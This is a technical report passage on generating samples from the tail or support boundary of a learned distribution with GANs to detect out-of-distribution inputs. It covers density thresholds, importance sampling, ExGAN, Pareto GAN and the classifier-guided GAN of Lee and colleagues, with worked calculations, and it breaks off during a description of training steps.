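# Generating samples from the tail of a learned distribution with GANs to detect out-of-distribution inputs

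## Out-of-distribution inputs, low-density regions and GANs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, or normal. Developers usually have plenty of normal data but few or no OOD examples. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups tried to create substitutes for the missing examples using generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks that learn to produce new samples resembling a dataset. They changed the training so that the samples fell at the edge of the normal data, where data points are sparse.

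### A digit classifier and a picture of a shoe

A classifier that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes ends in a softmax layer, which turns ten raw scores into ten probabilities that add up to 1, one for each digit. It has no class for "none of these", so if someone uploads a photograph of a shoe, the classifier still spreads the whole probability over the digits 0 to 9. Deployed models receive such inputs because nobody controls everything that reaches them.

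In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) released 70,000 product pictures in the same format as the standard digit images, 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. The ten classes include sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a digit classifier that got only 0.51% of test digits wrong, then gave it the fashion pictures. Its mean confidence (the largest of the ten class probabilities, averaged over images) was 0.991 on digits and 0.654 on fashion. A simple detector that rejects low-confidence inputs would therefore catch most of the clothes and shoes, but 0.654 is still high for pictures that contain no digit. Random noise can produce even higher confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks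 and Gimpel (2016) measured a mean confidence of 91% when they gave their own digit classifier Gaussian noise.

The obvious remedy is to train a second network to separate normal inputs from foreign ones, which requires examples of both. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons why foreign examples are hard to collect: developers may know nothing in advance about what will arrive, and the space of possible inputs is too large to cover. Naively training on normal examples alone does not work either. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) points out that a one-class problem has a trivial solution, in which the network labels every input "normal" and makes no training error.

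Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's internal features, such as those of the digit classifier, cannot be relied on to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Training a network to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn what separates both from an airplane. The network may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane happens to share a feature that distinguishes the two.

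### Density, tail and boundary

Density is how much probability a distribution places per unit of volume around a point. In one dimension volume is just length. For the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density at $x$ is $e^{-x^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which gives these values:

| Point x | Density at x | Share of draws at least this far from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 100% |
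| 1 | 0.242 | 31.7% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 4.6% |
| 2.715 | 0.010 | 0.66% |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.27% |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.006% |

The support of a distribution is the region where its density is above zero. A Gaussian's support is the whole line, so it has no edge, and a working definition needs a cut-off. Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Boundary of Distribution Support Generator (BDSG)*, count a test input as anomalous when its density under the learned model is 0, but in practice they replace the 0 with a small threshold ε. With ε = 0.01, the support boundary of a standard Gaussian is the two points −2.715 and 2.715. The tail is the region beyond these points, where the density is low but not zero. Roughly one draw in 150 lands there, so collecting tail samples by random sampling is slow.

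In two dimensions the boundary becomes a closed curve. Data that form separate clusters, as ten kinds of digit might, can have a separate curve around each cluster, and a generator then has to cover all the curves. A value of ε is meaningful only for a given choice of units, because density depends on units. If the same draws are recorded in a unit ten times as large, the point 2 becomes 0.2, the standard deviation becomes 0.1, and the density at every point in the table rises tenfold.

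A point is in the tail if it lies where the distribution has low density, and it is OOD if it came from a different distribution, so a tail sample need not be OOD. A badly slanted 7 with an odd crossbar is still a 7 that somebody wrote, and a draw of 3.1 from the Gaussian above is still a draw from that Gaussian. Li and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that outliers may lie in low-density regions of the training distribution even when no shift has occurred.

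Suppose a second source produces numbers with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. A detector that flags everything with density below 0.01 under the first Gaussian would flag 0.66% of the draws from that Gaussian. It would also miss about 10% of the draws from the second source, because they fall where the first Gaussian's density is above 0.01. No choice of the threshold ε removes both errors. Using tail samples as stand-ins for OOD inputs therefore relies on the two being similar enough to be useful, and for some inputs density is a bad guide altogether.

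### The GAN objective and its best discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the two-network design. The generator G takes a vector of random numbers z, the noise, and outputs a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. Training is a contest over one quantity:

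$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G), \qquad V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}\bigl[\log D(x)\bigr] \; + \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise } z}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)\bigr]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real samples x in the first term and over noise vectors z in the second. The first term is large when D scores real data near 1, and the second is large when D scores generated samples near 0. Training alternates between updating D to raise V and updating G to lower it.

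Hold G fixed, and write $p_{\text{data}}$ for the density of the real data and $p_g$ for the density of the generated samples. A single point x then contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to V. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1-D(x))$, and so the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

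*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes this as a local density ratio, which the network learns without access to either density. Goodfellow and colleagues then proved that, with unlimited capacity, V under the best discriminator reaches its minimum of −log 4 exactly when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, at which point D* is 1/2 everywhere.

This is the goal in image generation but a problem for anomaly detection. If the generator has matched the Gaussian of the table, both densities are 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.00013 at x = 4, so the score is 1/2 at both points. The discriminator therefore can't distinguish the middle of the data from its far tail. The proof leaves D undefined where both densities are zero, which is where one would expect the shoe to be, so the score there depends on how the network extrapolates.

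Wang, Zhang and Liu (2018), in *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks*, described how the discriminator changes during training. Early on, the generator produces near-random samples, and the discriminator draws a loose boundary far from the normal data. As the samples improve, the boundary tightens, and for a while the discriminator is a usable detector. It then degenerates as the generated distribution converges on the real one. Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019), in *Fence GAN*, made the same complaint about the loss function, which pushes generated samples to overlap the data rather than surround it.

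*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, cautions that a theorem about the ideal objective does not make practical alternating training stable. *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) disputes the conclusion that a converged discriminator can only guess whether a sample is real or generated. In practice, a GAN fits a continuous distribution to a finite set of training points, and according to the paper, the converged discriminator gives high values to the training samples and low values to samples far from them.

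That objection seems fair, but any such signal still depends on what the generator produced during training. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) quotes a warning from the researcher who introduced GANs that the discriminator "is not a generalized detector of weird things" and is useful for anomaly detection only if the generator's output can be made to resemble the anomalies one expects.

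A tail generator is therefore trained to push its samples into the tail or onto the support boundary. If it spreads them evenly over two strips, from 2.715 to 3.715 and from −3.715 to −2.715, then $p_g$ is 0.5 inside the strips and 0 elsewhere. The best discriminator, D*, now gives a score of 0.399/(0.399 + 0) = 1 at x = 0 and 0.0044/(0.0044 + 0.5), or about 0.009, at x = 3, so its score separates the bulk of the data from the edge.

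Further out, at x = 6, the Gaussian density is tiny but positive and $p_g$ is 0, so the formula again gives an ideal score of 1. A tail generator therefore helps detect distant inputs only if the network also gives low scores beyond the strip, which the objective does not require. Lee and colleagues offered the intuition that low scores spread outward in this way and supported it with experiments, but did not prove it.

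The generator also has to cover the whole edge of the distribution, and mode collapse can prevent this. In mode collapse, the generator maps many different noise vectors to nearly the same output. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that this could happen when G trains too long without an update to D, and called it "the Helvetica scenario". Just as a collapsed image generator keeps producing the same few pictures, a collapsed tail generator might produce only values near +3 and none on the other side of the Gaussian, where out-of-distribution inputs could then go undetected.

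### Samples without a density

Knowing the density would help in placing samples where it equals ε, but an ordinary GAN does not provide it. Goodfellow and colleagues listed the lack of an explicit $p_g(x)$ as one of the method's main disadvantages. The generator only maps noise to data, so there is no direct way to compute how probable a given image is. Often no ordinary density exists at all. For example, the digit generator of Ngo and colleagues turns 200 noise values into 784 pixels, so its outputs lie in a set with zero volume in pixel space.

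A normalizing flow is a generator that avoids this by being invertible, with as many noise values as data values. Each x then comes from exactly one z, and the change-of-variables formula gives the density:

$$p_g(x) = p_z(G^{-1}(x)) \, \left|\det J_G\right|^{-1}$$

Here $p_z$ is the density of the noise and $J_G$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of G's outputs with respect to its inputs, taken at $z = G^{-1}(x)$. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which G scales volume near that point, and the density is divided by this factor. For G(z) = 2z with Gaussian noise, the point x = 3 comes from z = 1.5, where the noise density is 0.130. G doubles lengths, so the density at x = 3 is half that, 0.065.

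The determinant is the hard part for images. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) shows how to make a standard image architecture invertible by adding a normalisation step to its training. It also gives a tractable approximation of the log-determinant, so one network can produce both samples and densities.

### Datasets, test designs and scores

Studies in this area often use three image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 73,257 training and 26,032 test digits from photographs of house numbers. These datasets are small and old, but the survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) still lists CIFAR-10 among the popular in-distribution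 sets, and MNIST and SVHN as OOD sets of the easier, "far" kind.

Researchers turn these collections into detection problems in several ways. In a leave-one-out test, one class is the anomaly and all the others are normal. Ngo and colleagues trained on 80% of the images from nine digit classes, then tested on the remaining 20% plus every image of the tenth digit, and repeated this for each digit. In a one-class test, such as the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wang and colleagues, one class is normal and the other nine are anomalies. Other experiments take the anomalies from a different dataset, such as SVHN when CIFAR-10 is normal. Scores from different designs are not comparable, because the normal data form many clusters in some designs and perhaps only one in others.

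Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*, object that the choice of held-out class in the leave-one-out test is arbitrary and that real anomalies do not come from a finite list of classes.

The most common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector rates a random OOD input as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sabuhi, Bezemer and colleagues (2021), in *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection*, found AUROC in 53% of the 128 papers they reviewed. For the two Gaussians above, with density as the score, AUROC is about 0.995. AUROC can fall close to 0.5 when a held-out class resembles a normal one. Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and a standard detector built on its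 features reached only 0.537 on dogs.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a deployed detector has to use one. The true negative rate (TNR) at 95% true positive rate measures performance at a single threshold. Normal inputs count as positives here, so the threshold is set where the detector accepts 95% of them, and the TNR is the share of OOD inputs it then rejects. Some papers report the complement, the false positive rate. Hein and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.972 and a TNR of 87.9% for their digit classifier when it was shown fashion pictures. Their CIFAR-10 classifier, shown SVHN house numbers, had an AUROC of 0.850 but a TNR of 21.7%, so it accepted nearly four in five house numbers as normal.

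Neither score depends on how rare OOD inputs are in practice. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that accepts 95% of normal inputs and rejects 90% of OOD ones raises about 55 false alarms for every OOD input it catches. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends on the proportion of anomalies in the test set.

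## Sampling rare events: chance, importance weights and ExGAN

Random draws from a standard Gaussian only occasionally land beyond ±2.715, and the number of draws needed to reach more extreme values grows quickly. People who simulate floods, structural failures or market crashes faced this problem long before GANs existed. Their standard solution is importance sampling, in which they draw from a different distribution that reaches the rare region often, then weight each draw to correct for the change. A tail generator produces rare samples without many draws or weights, but its samples give no information about how probable the tail is.

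### Waiting for a draw above 4

The chance p that a standard Gaussian draw exceeds 4 is about 3.2 in 100,000. Plain Monte Carlo estimates p by drawing N values and counting the share above 4. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, give the relative error (the estimate's typical error divided by p) as $1/\sqrt{Np}$. A relative error of 10% therefore needs $N = 100/p$, or about 3.2 million draws, of which about a hundred land above 4. All figures in this example were calculated for this report.

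Now draw from a Gaussian centred at 4, so that half the draws land above 4. This second distribution is the proposal, and the original one is the target. The weight of a draw x is the target's density divided by the proposal's:

$$\frac{f(x)}{g(x)} = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x}$$

A draw at 4 has a weight of 0.00034 and a draw at 5 a weight of 0.000006. Draws below 4 count as zero. The expected value of the average over all draws is p, so changing the distribution introduces no bias. The mean square of these terms is $e^{16}\,P(X>8)$, or about 5.5 times $p^2$, which makes the relative variance 4.5/N. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 450 draws, roughly 7,000 times fewer than before.

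The number of draws a proposal needs depends on how well it matches the rare part of the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that this number is roughly $e^L$, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log weight over draws from the target. For a rare event, the target is the original distribution restricted to the event and rescaled to total probability 1. In the example, $e^L$ is about 4 for the proposal centred at 4 and exactly 1/p, about 31,600, for plain sampling. These are order-of-magnitude figures for getting any usable estimate, and 10% accuracy requires about a hundred times as many draws in both cases.

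Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) turned the rule into an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. The estimate converges if and only if the rescaled weight of a typical draw from the true rare region becomes negligible compared with N. Under plain sampling that weight is always 1/p, so Np has to grow without limit. They also caution that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster than the best importance sampler when both converge.

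### How the weights fail in 784 dimensions

The proposal centred at 4 works because the location of the rare region is known and there is only one dimension. Suppose instead that the target is a standard Gaussian with 784 coordinates, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. The proposal is centred correctly but is 20% too wide in every coordinate. With a proposal of standard deviation s, the mean squared weight in one coordinate is

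$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2 - 1/s^2}} \approx 1.050 \quad \text{for } s = 1.2$$

The ideal value is 1, but even a 5% excess per coordinate becomes enormous over 784 coordinates, because they are independent and their weights multiply. The product is $1.050^{784}$, or about $5 \times 10^{16}$ using the unrounded base (own calculation). *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that a sample much larger than the mean squared weight is enough to guarantee accuracy. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that criteria based on variance often require far more draws than necessary. Their own rule gives about $10^{10}$ draws here, which is still far too many if a network has to produce an image for each one.

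The estimate fails because the proposal almost never produces points as close to the centre as the target does. Draws from the target lie about 28 units from the centre and draws from the proposal about 33.6, and both distances vary by less than 1 unit. Fewer than one proposal draw in 100 billion comes as close to the centre as a typical target draw. The rest have tiny weights, typically around $10^{-13}$, although the true average weight is 1. Someone who made a million draws would get an average weight far below 1 and might not notice, because the sample would contain almost none of the large weights that make up the difference. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore warn against judging convergence by the variance of the draws themselves.

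### Learned samplers that keep their weights

Importance sampling requires the proposal's density, so a learned proposal has to be a network with a computable density. *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts normalizing flows, which give exact densities, with diffusion models, which are more flexible but do not give exact likelihoods. Diffusion models generate a sample by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the rare region, then trains a normalizing flow on top of the mixture to follow the region's shape more closely. The importance weights can still be calculated from the flow's density.

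Subedi and colleagues' method, DireSMC, weights diffusion samples without knowing their density. It starts with a population of noise vectors and nudges each one towards the rare event at every denoising step. Each step is a Gaussian draw, and the nudge moves the Gaussian's centre without changing its spread, so the ratio of the densities with and without the nudge is a simple formula, like $e^{8-4x}$ above. The method multiplies these ratios into a running weight for each sample. When a few samples hold most of the total weight, it copies samples with large weights, drops those with small weights and resets the weights, which stops the collapse seen in 784 dimensions from building up over the steps.

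Subedi and colleagues tested the method on a climate emulator, a diffusion model that imitates a computationally intensive physical simulation. They estimated the probability of a July both very hot and very dry over the US Pacific Northwest and compared the estimates with reference values from about 10 million ordinary samples. For events with probabilities of 0.0031, 0.00021 and 0.000014, the estimates were 0.97, 0.99 and 1.04 times the reference values. The net speed-ups over plain Monte Carlo were 9, 47 and 1,413 times. These are probabilities under the emulator, so they include any error in how it learned the climate. The error from using a limited number of denoising steps also grew as the event became rarer.

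The review *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) also separates samplers built on exact likelihoods from the problem of estimating a diffusion model's likelihood.

### Moving the samples instead of weighting them

A tail generator is instead trained with a score that measures how far each generated point is from where it should be. Training uses the gradient of this score to update the generator. The score may come from a discriminator or a density model.

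Suppose the score is the squared gap between the Gaussian density at x and the threshold 0.01. If the generator outputs 1.5, the density there is 0.130, which is too high. The score's derivative there is −0.046, so a gradient step of size 1 would move the output to about 1.546, and further steps would carry it towards 2.715 (own calculation). Every draw yields a correction, including draws from the middle of the data, so the method never discards or weights a sample. After training, generating a boundary sample takes one new noise vector and one pass through the network.

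The correction is weak where the score's gradient is small. At x = 8 the Gaussian density is about $5 \times 10^{-15}$ and almost flat, so the same score would barely move the point back. Zero loss also does not require any particular spread of samples. A generator that sends 90% of its outputs to +2.715 and 10% to −2.715 has the same zero loss as one that splits them evenly. The share of samples in a region therefore depends on chance during training and cannot be used to estimate the region's probability under the data.

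An engineer estimating flood risk could not accept this, but someone training a detector often can, because training requires negative examples near the edge but not an estimate of how often real data fall there. An uneven spread still has some effect, because the ideal discriminator's score at a point depends on the density of generated samples there. A thinly covered stretch of boundary gets higher scores and looks more normal than it should.

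### Does Fence GAN need δ⁻² tail points?

In the BDSG paper, Dionelis and colleagues make a stronger claim for the gain in efficiency. They write that Fence GAN, an earlier tail generator, estimates the density of x given that the discriminator score D(x) is below δ, and that this takes at least $\delta^{-2}$ points on the tail. They give no derivation, and their two citations come after the next sentence, which makes the weaker claim that sampling may produce no points in a low-probability region.

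If δ is the probability that a draw lands in the tail, it takes 1/δ draws on average to get one tail sample, or 100 draws when δ = 0.01. Estimating δ with relative error r takes about $1/(r^2\delta)$ draws. This equals $\delta^{-2}$ only if $r = \sqrt{\delta}$, which means a 10% error at δ = 0.01 but a 1% error at δ = 0.0001 (own calculation). The $\delta^{-2}$ figure could also come from the textbook bound on the standard error of a proportion estimated from n draws, $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which equals δ when $n = 1/(4\delta^2)$. But that bound is for the worst case, a proportion of one half. For a rare event, the standard error is close to $\sqrt{\delta/n}$, which falls to δ after 1/δ draws.

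Also, δ in the claim is a threshold on the discriminator's score, and a score below 0.01 need not occur with probability 0.01. If a GAN matches its data perfectly, the discriminator's score is 1/2 everywhere, so it never falls below 0.01.

The claim also describes a calculation that Fence GAN does not perform. At each update, Ngo and colleagues pass a batch of noise vectors through the generator and average a penalty for scores that differ from a target value, which they set to 0.1 for MNIST. They do not estimate a conditional density or wait for real or generated points to fall below a threshold.

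Rarity does matter for the discriminator, which has to learn from real data where the edge lies. In their MNIST test, Ngo and colleagues trained on about 50,000 images of nine digits. If 0.66% of those images lay beyond the boundary, the same share as for the Gaussian, there would be only about 330 of them (own calculation). BDSG has the same difficulty, since its density model learns the edge from the same kind of training set. The claim of $\delta^{-2}$ points therefore does not establish an advantage for BDSG.

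### Importance weights from a discriminator

In the TailGAN paper, Dionelis and colleagues say their method avoids the rarity problem without "requiring importance sampling". They cite *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hjelm, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) at that point, but that paper uses importance weights for another purpose.

Its starting point is the density ratio in the formula for the best discriminator, which can be rearranged as

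$$w(x) = \frac{D^*(x)}{1 - D^*(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

This is an importance weight with the data as target and the generator as proposal. Hjelm and colleagues needed such weights to generate discrete data, such as text or images with only black and white pixels. A GAN normally trains its generator by passing gradients from the discriminator back through the generated sample. But if the generator's last operation is to choose a character, a small change in its parameters usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

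Their method samples several candidates for each noise vector, computes w for each, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then raises the generator's probability of producing each candidate in proportion to its weight. For example, three candidates with discriminator scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 have raw weights of 1, 4 and 0.25, which become 0.19, 0.76 and 0.05. Rescaling within each noise vector reduces the variance caused by estimating one normalising constant for all samples. The weights are exact only if the discriminator is perfect.

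The "boundary" in the name is the discriminator's decision boundary, where D = 1/2 and w = 1. A generator that reaches it everywhere has matched the data, which is the opposite of what a tail generator should do. TailGAN uses no importance weights, but neither does an ordinary GAN for continuous images, so its comparison with this work does not show that TailGAN needs fewer tail samples.

The ratio could be used to recover some of the lost probability information. The generator in the earlier example spreads its samples evenly over the strips from 2.715 to 3.715 on either side of zero. With the ideal discriminator, the average of D/(1 − D) over these samples is 0.0064, the Gaussian's true probability of landing in the strips (own calculation). The method cannot estimate the probability beyond 3.715, where there are no samples, and for images the generated samples may have no ordinary density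 to divide by. A real discriminator would also have to estimate very small ratios accurately.

### ExGAN on US rainfall maps

*ExGAN* (Bhatia, Jain and Hooi; preprint 2020, AAAI 2021) trains a generator to produce rare samples at a chosen level of rarity. The method is intended for stress-testing, for instance of a city's flood defences, and the paper includes no OOD detection experiment.

The user supplies a function E(x) that measures how extreme a sample is, and a probability τ. For example, the user sets τ = 0.01 to request a sample whose extremeness only 1% of real samples exceed. In the experiments, x was a map of one day's rain over the United States, which Bhatia and colleagues shrank to 64 by 64 pixels, and E(x) was the total rainfall. A 100-year flood corresponds to τ = 1/36,500. The training maps covered 2010 to 2016, or 2,557 days if none are missing, so they would include a 100-year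 flood only by luck.

The first step, distribution shifting, makes the training set more extreme while keeping its size constant. In each round, ExGAN trains a GAN on the current set, keeps the most extreme fraction c = 0.75 of the remaining real maps, and fills the rest of the set with the most extreme maps the GAN generates. With 2,557 maps, the first round keeps the 1,917 wettest real ones, generates 854 new ones and adds the wettest 640 of those. After k = 10 rounds, the set contains the wettest $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%, of the real maps. That is about 144 real maps alongside some 2,400 generated ones (own calculation). The final network therefore learns mostly from the output of earlier networks, and can pick up any flaws in the storms they generate.

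The second step estimates how much rain corresponds to τ, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the far tails of distributions. A central theorem says that, for a large class of distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that this excess is larger than y is

$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

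Here σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, falling only as a power of y. The standard Gaussian has ξ = 0, and the approximation is already close at a threshold of 4. Of the draws above 4, 10.7% also exceed 4.5, compared with 10.9% for an exponential with the same mean excess (own calculation).

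Because the shifted set represents only the top $c^k$ of the original distribution, an event with probability τ in the original has probability

$$\tau' = \frac{\tau}{c^k}$$

in the shifted one. For τ = 0.001, τ' is about 0.018. Bhatia and colleagues fit σ and ξ to the rainfall totals of the shifted set and read off the level e′ that the fitted distribution exceeds with probability τ′.

The last step trains a conditional generator, which takes the desired rainfall total e as an input alongside the noise. An extra loss term penalises the relative gap between the requested and the produced total:

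$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}} = \mathbb{E}_{z,e}\left[\frac{|e - \mathsf{E}(G(z,e))|}{e}\right]$$

To generate a sample at level τ, the user feeds in e′ and runs the network once. The comparison method trained an ordinary convolutional GAN (DCGAN) on all the maps and used rejection sampling: it kept generating until a map came within 10% of the required total. If the GAN had learned the tail correctly, the time per accepted map would grow in proportion to 1/τ. The times for 100 samples were:

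| Extremeness probability τ | DCGAN with rejection | ExGAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.230 s | 0.002 s |
| 0.01 | 7.564 s | 0.002 s |
| 0.001 | not one sample in an hour | 0.002 s |
| 0.0001 | not one sample in an hour | 0.002 s |

As τ fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the baseline took 6 times as long, close to the expected 5. If the time had kept growing in proportion to 1/τ, 100 samples at τ = 0.001 would have taken about 76 seconds (own calculation), but the baseline produced none in an hour. Slow sampling can't explain this, and the DCGAN's tail was probably so much thinner than the data's that it rarely or never produced such extreme maps. The table therefore reflects differences in what the two networks learned as well as in speed. It also leaves out ExGAN's training, which consisted of one run of 500 passes through the data, further rounds of 100 passes each, and training for the conditional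 network.

Bhatia and colleagues measured sample quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images inside a neural network; lower is better. The usual network recognises everyday objects, so they substituted one trained on the test maps, which came from 2017 to 2020 and were all wetter than 95% of the training days. ExGAN scored 0.0236, compared with 0.0406 for the most extreme DCGAN samples. ExGAN also reconstructed unseen extreme maps more closely, with an error of 0.0172 against DCGAN's 0.0292.

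An ablation separates the effects of distribution shifting and conditioning. A conditional generator trained without shifting had an FID of 0.0493, no better than the DCGAN's, but its reconstruction error was 0.0166, slightly lower than ExGAN's. Shifting thus seems to account for the improvement in FID, and conditioning for the improvement in reconstruction error. Slower shifting also improved FID. For the same total shift, FID was 0.0367 with two large steps and 0.0223 with 27 small ones, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

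The generated rainfall was on average within 3.14% of the requested total, but none of these tests checks whether real rainfall exceeds that total with probability τ. At τ = 0.001, one would expect only two or three of the training days to be that wet, and at τ = 0.0001 most likely none, so whether τ is right depends on the fitted curve. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they lose theoretical guarantees by using GANs.

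For OOD detection, the choice of E is a greater obstacle. E has to be differentiable, because the extra loss term passes gradients through it, and the user has to know beforehand how unusual inputs will differ. When E is total rainfall, a map with a bizarre pattern of rain but an average total is not extreme. Bhatia and colleagues suggest learning E with a neural network. E could also be the negative log-density from a flow, which would make ExGAN similar to the tail generators built for detection.

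### Generators and heavy tails

ExGAN is meant to generate samples at any τ, but a network's architecture limits how extreme its samples can be. Huster, Cohen and colleagues (2021) note in *Pareto GAN* that common networks have bounded slope, meaning that moving the input by one unit moves the output by at most some fixed number K. If the noise is bounded, so is the output. They trained a GAN with uniform noise on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails, and every sample it produced lay between −15 and 15. ExGAN's generator ends in a tanh layer, which also bounds the output by squeezing it into the range from −1 to 1, so no pixel can show more precipitation than the top of the normalised scale.

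Gaussian noise is unbounded, but a ReLU network cannot turn it into a heavy-tailed output. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so a network built from them is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces. Far enough from zero, the network only scales and shifts its input, so the output's tail is still Gaussian. Suppose a network with slope at most K = 10 takes one noise value and sends 0 to 0. Its output can exceed 100 only if the noise is above 10 or below -10, which has a probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-23}$. A standard Cauchy variable exceeds 100 with a probability of 0.003 (own calculation). More training cannot close this gap unless the slope becomes much larger.

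The limit matters little for tail generators for images, since pixel values have a fixed range and the boundary lies at a finite distance. It could matter for financial data or network traffic. There, a generator might fail to reach extremes that belong to the normal data, and a detector trained on its samples might then draw the boundary too close to the bulk of the data.

Huster and colleagues instead feed the network heavy-tailed noise, $Z = (U^{-\xi} - 1)/\xi$, where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and ξ is the tail index they estimate from the data. They proved that the output then has the same tail index, unless the network bounds the output. ExGAN's generator also receives the requested total e, which follows a generalized Pareto distribution, but its tanh layer removes any heavy tail before the output.

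On the time gaps between 136 million keystrokes, the Pareto GAN's tail error was 21.1, compared with 59.5 for Gaussian noise and 67.8 for uniform noise. In a harder test with 1,000 dimensions, the Pareto GAN with the usual loss had a tail error of 197, worse than the 132 of a GAN with Gaussian noise. That loss averages distances between samples, and with tails this heavy the average can be infinite, which makes training unstable. Huster and colleagues reduced the error to 28 by averaging a root of each distance instead, which keeps the average finite.

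Later work has brought extreme value theory to diffusion models. *Beyond Linear Diffusions* (2025) transforms the data and changes the model's starting noise distribution, so that the model more easily learns how one quantity behaves when another is extreme. The method captured this behavior better in two toy problems and in financial returns, but the paper left extending it to conditions with many dimensions for future work.

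## A GAN guided by a classifier: Lee and colleagues, 2018

Lee and colleagues (ICLR 2018) guide a GAN with the uncertainty of a classifier trained on labelled normal data, so users don't have to specify in advance what makes a sample extreme, as they do with ExGAN. The generator learns to produce inputs that resemble the data but to which the classifier assigns roughly equal probability for every class. The classifier is trained to keep its predictions roughly uniform on those inputs, and its confidence then serves as the OOD score.

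### The joint loss

The method trains a generator G, a discriminator D and a classifier with parameters θ on one objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real }(x,y)}\bigl[-\log P_\theta(y|x)\bigr]}_{\text{classification}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated }x}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot|x))\bigr]}_{\text{uniformity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real }x}\bigl[\log D(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated }x}\bigl[\log(1-D(x))\bigr]}_{\text{GAN loss}}$$

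The classification term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label y a high probability. The uniformity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and the classifier's prediction. With ten classes, the divergence is 0 for a uniform prediction, 0.37 if one class gets 0.5 and the others share the rest equally, and 3.82 if one class gets 0.99 (own calculation). The weight of this term is β. Lee and colleagues call the sum of the first two terms the confidence loss. The last part is the ordinary GAN objective.

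The generator affects only the uniformity term and the GAN loss. If the classifier already gives uniform predictions everywhere outside the data, the uniformity term is close to 0 for any sample there, and the GAN loss pulls the sample towards the data. Once the sample enters a region where labelled examples keep the classifier confident, the uniformity term rises and pushes the sample back. Lee and colleagues therefore expected samples to settle on the low-density boundary. Dai and colleagues had built a related "bad GAN" in 2017 with a separate density model, which Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid because such models can take a lot of computation to train.

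Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of noise vectors and a batch of real inputs, and update D to tell real from generated samples.
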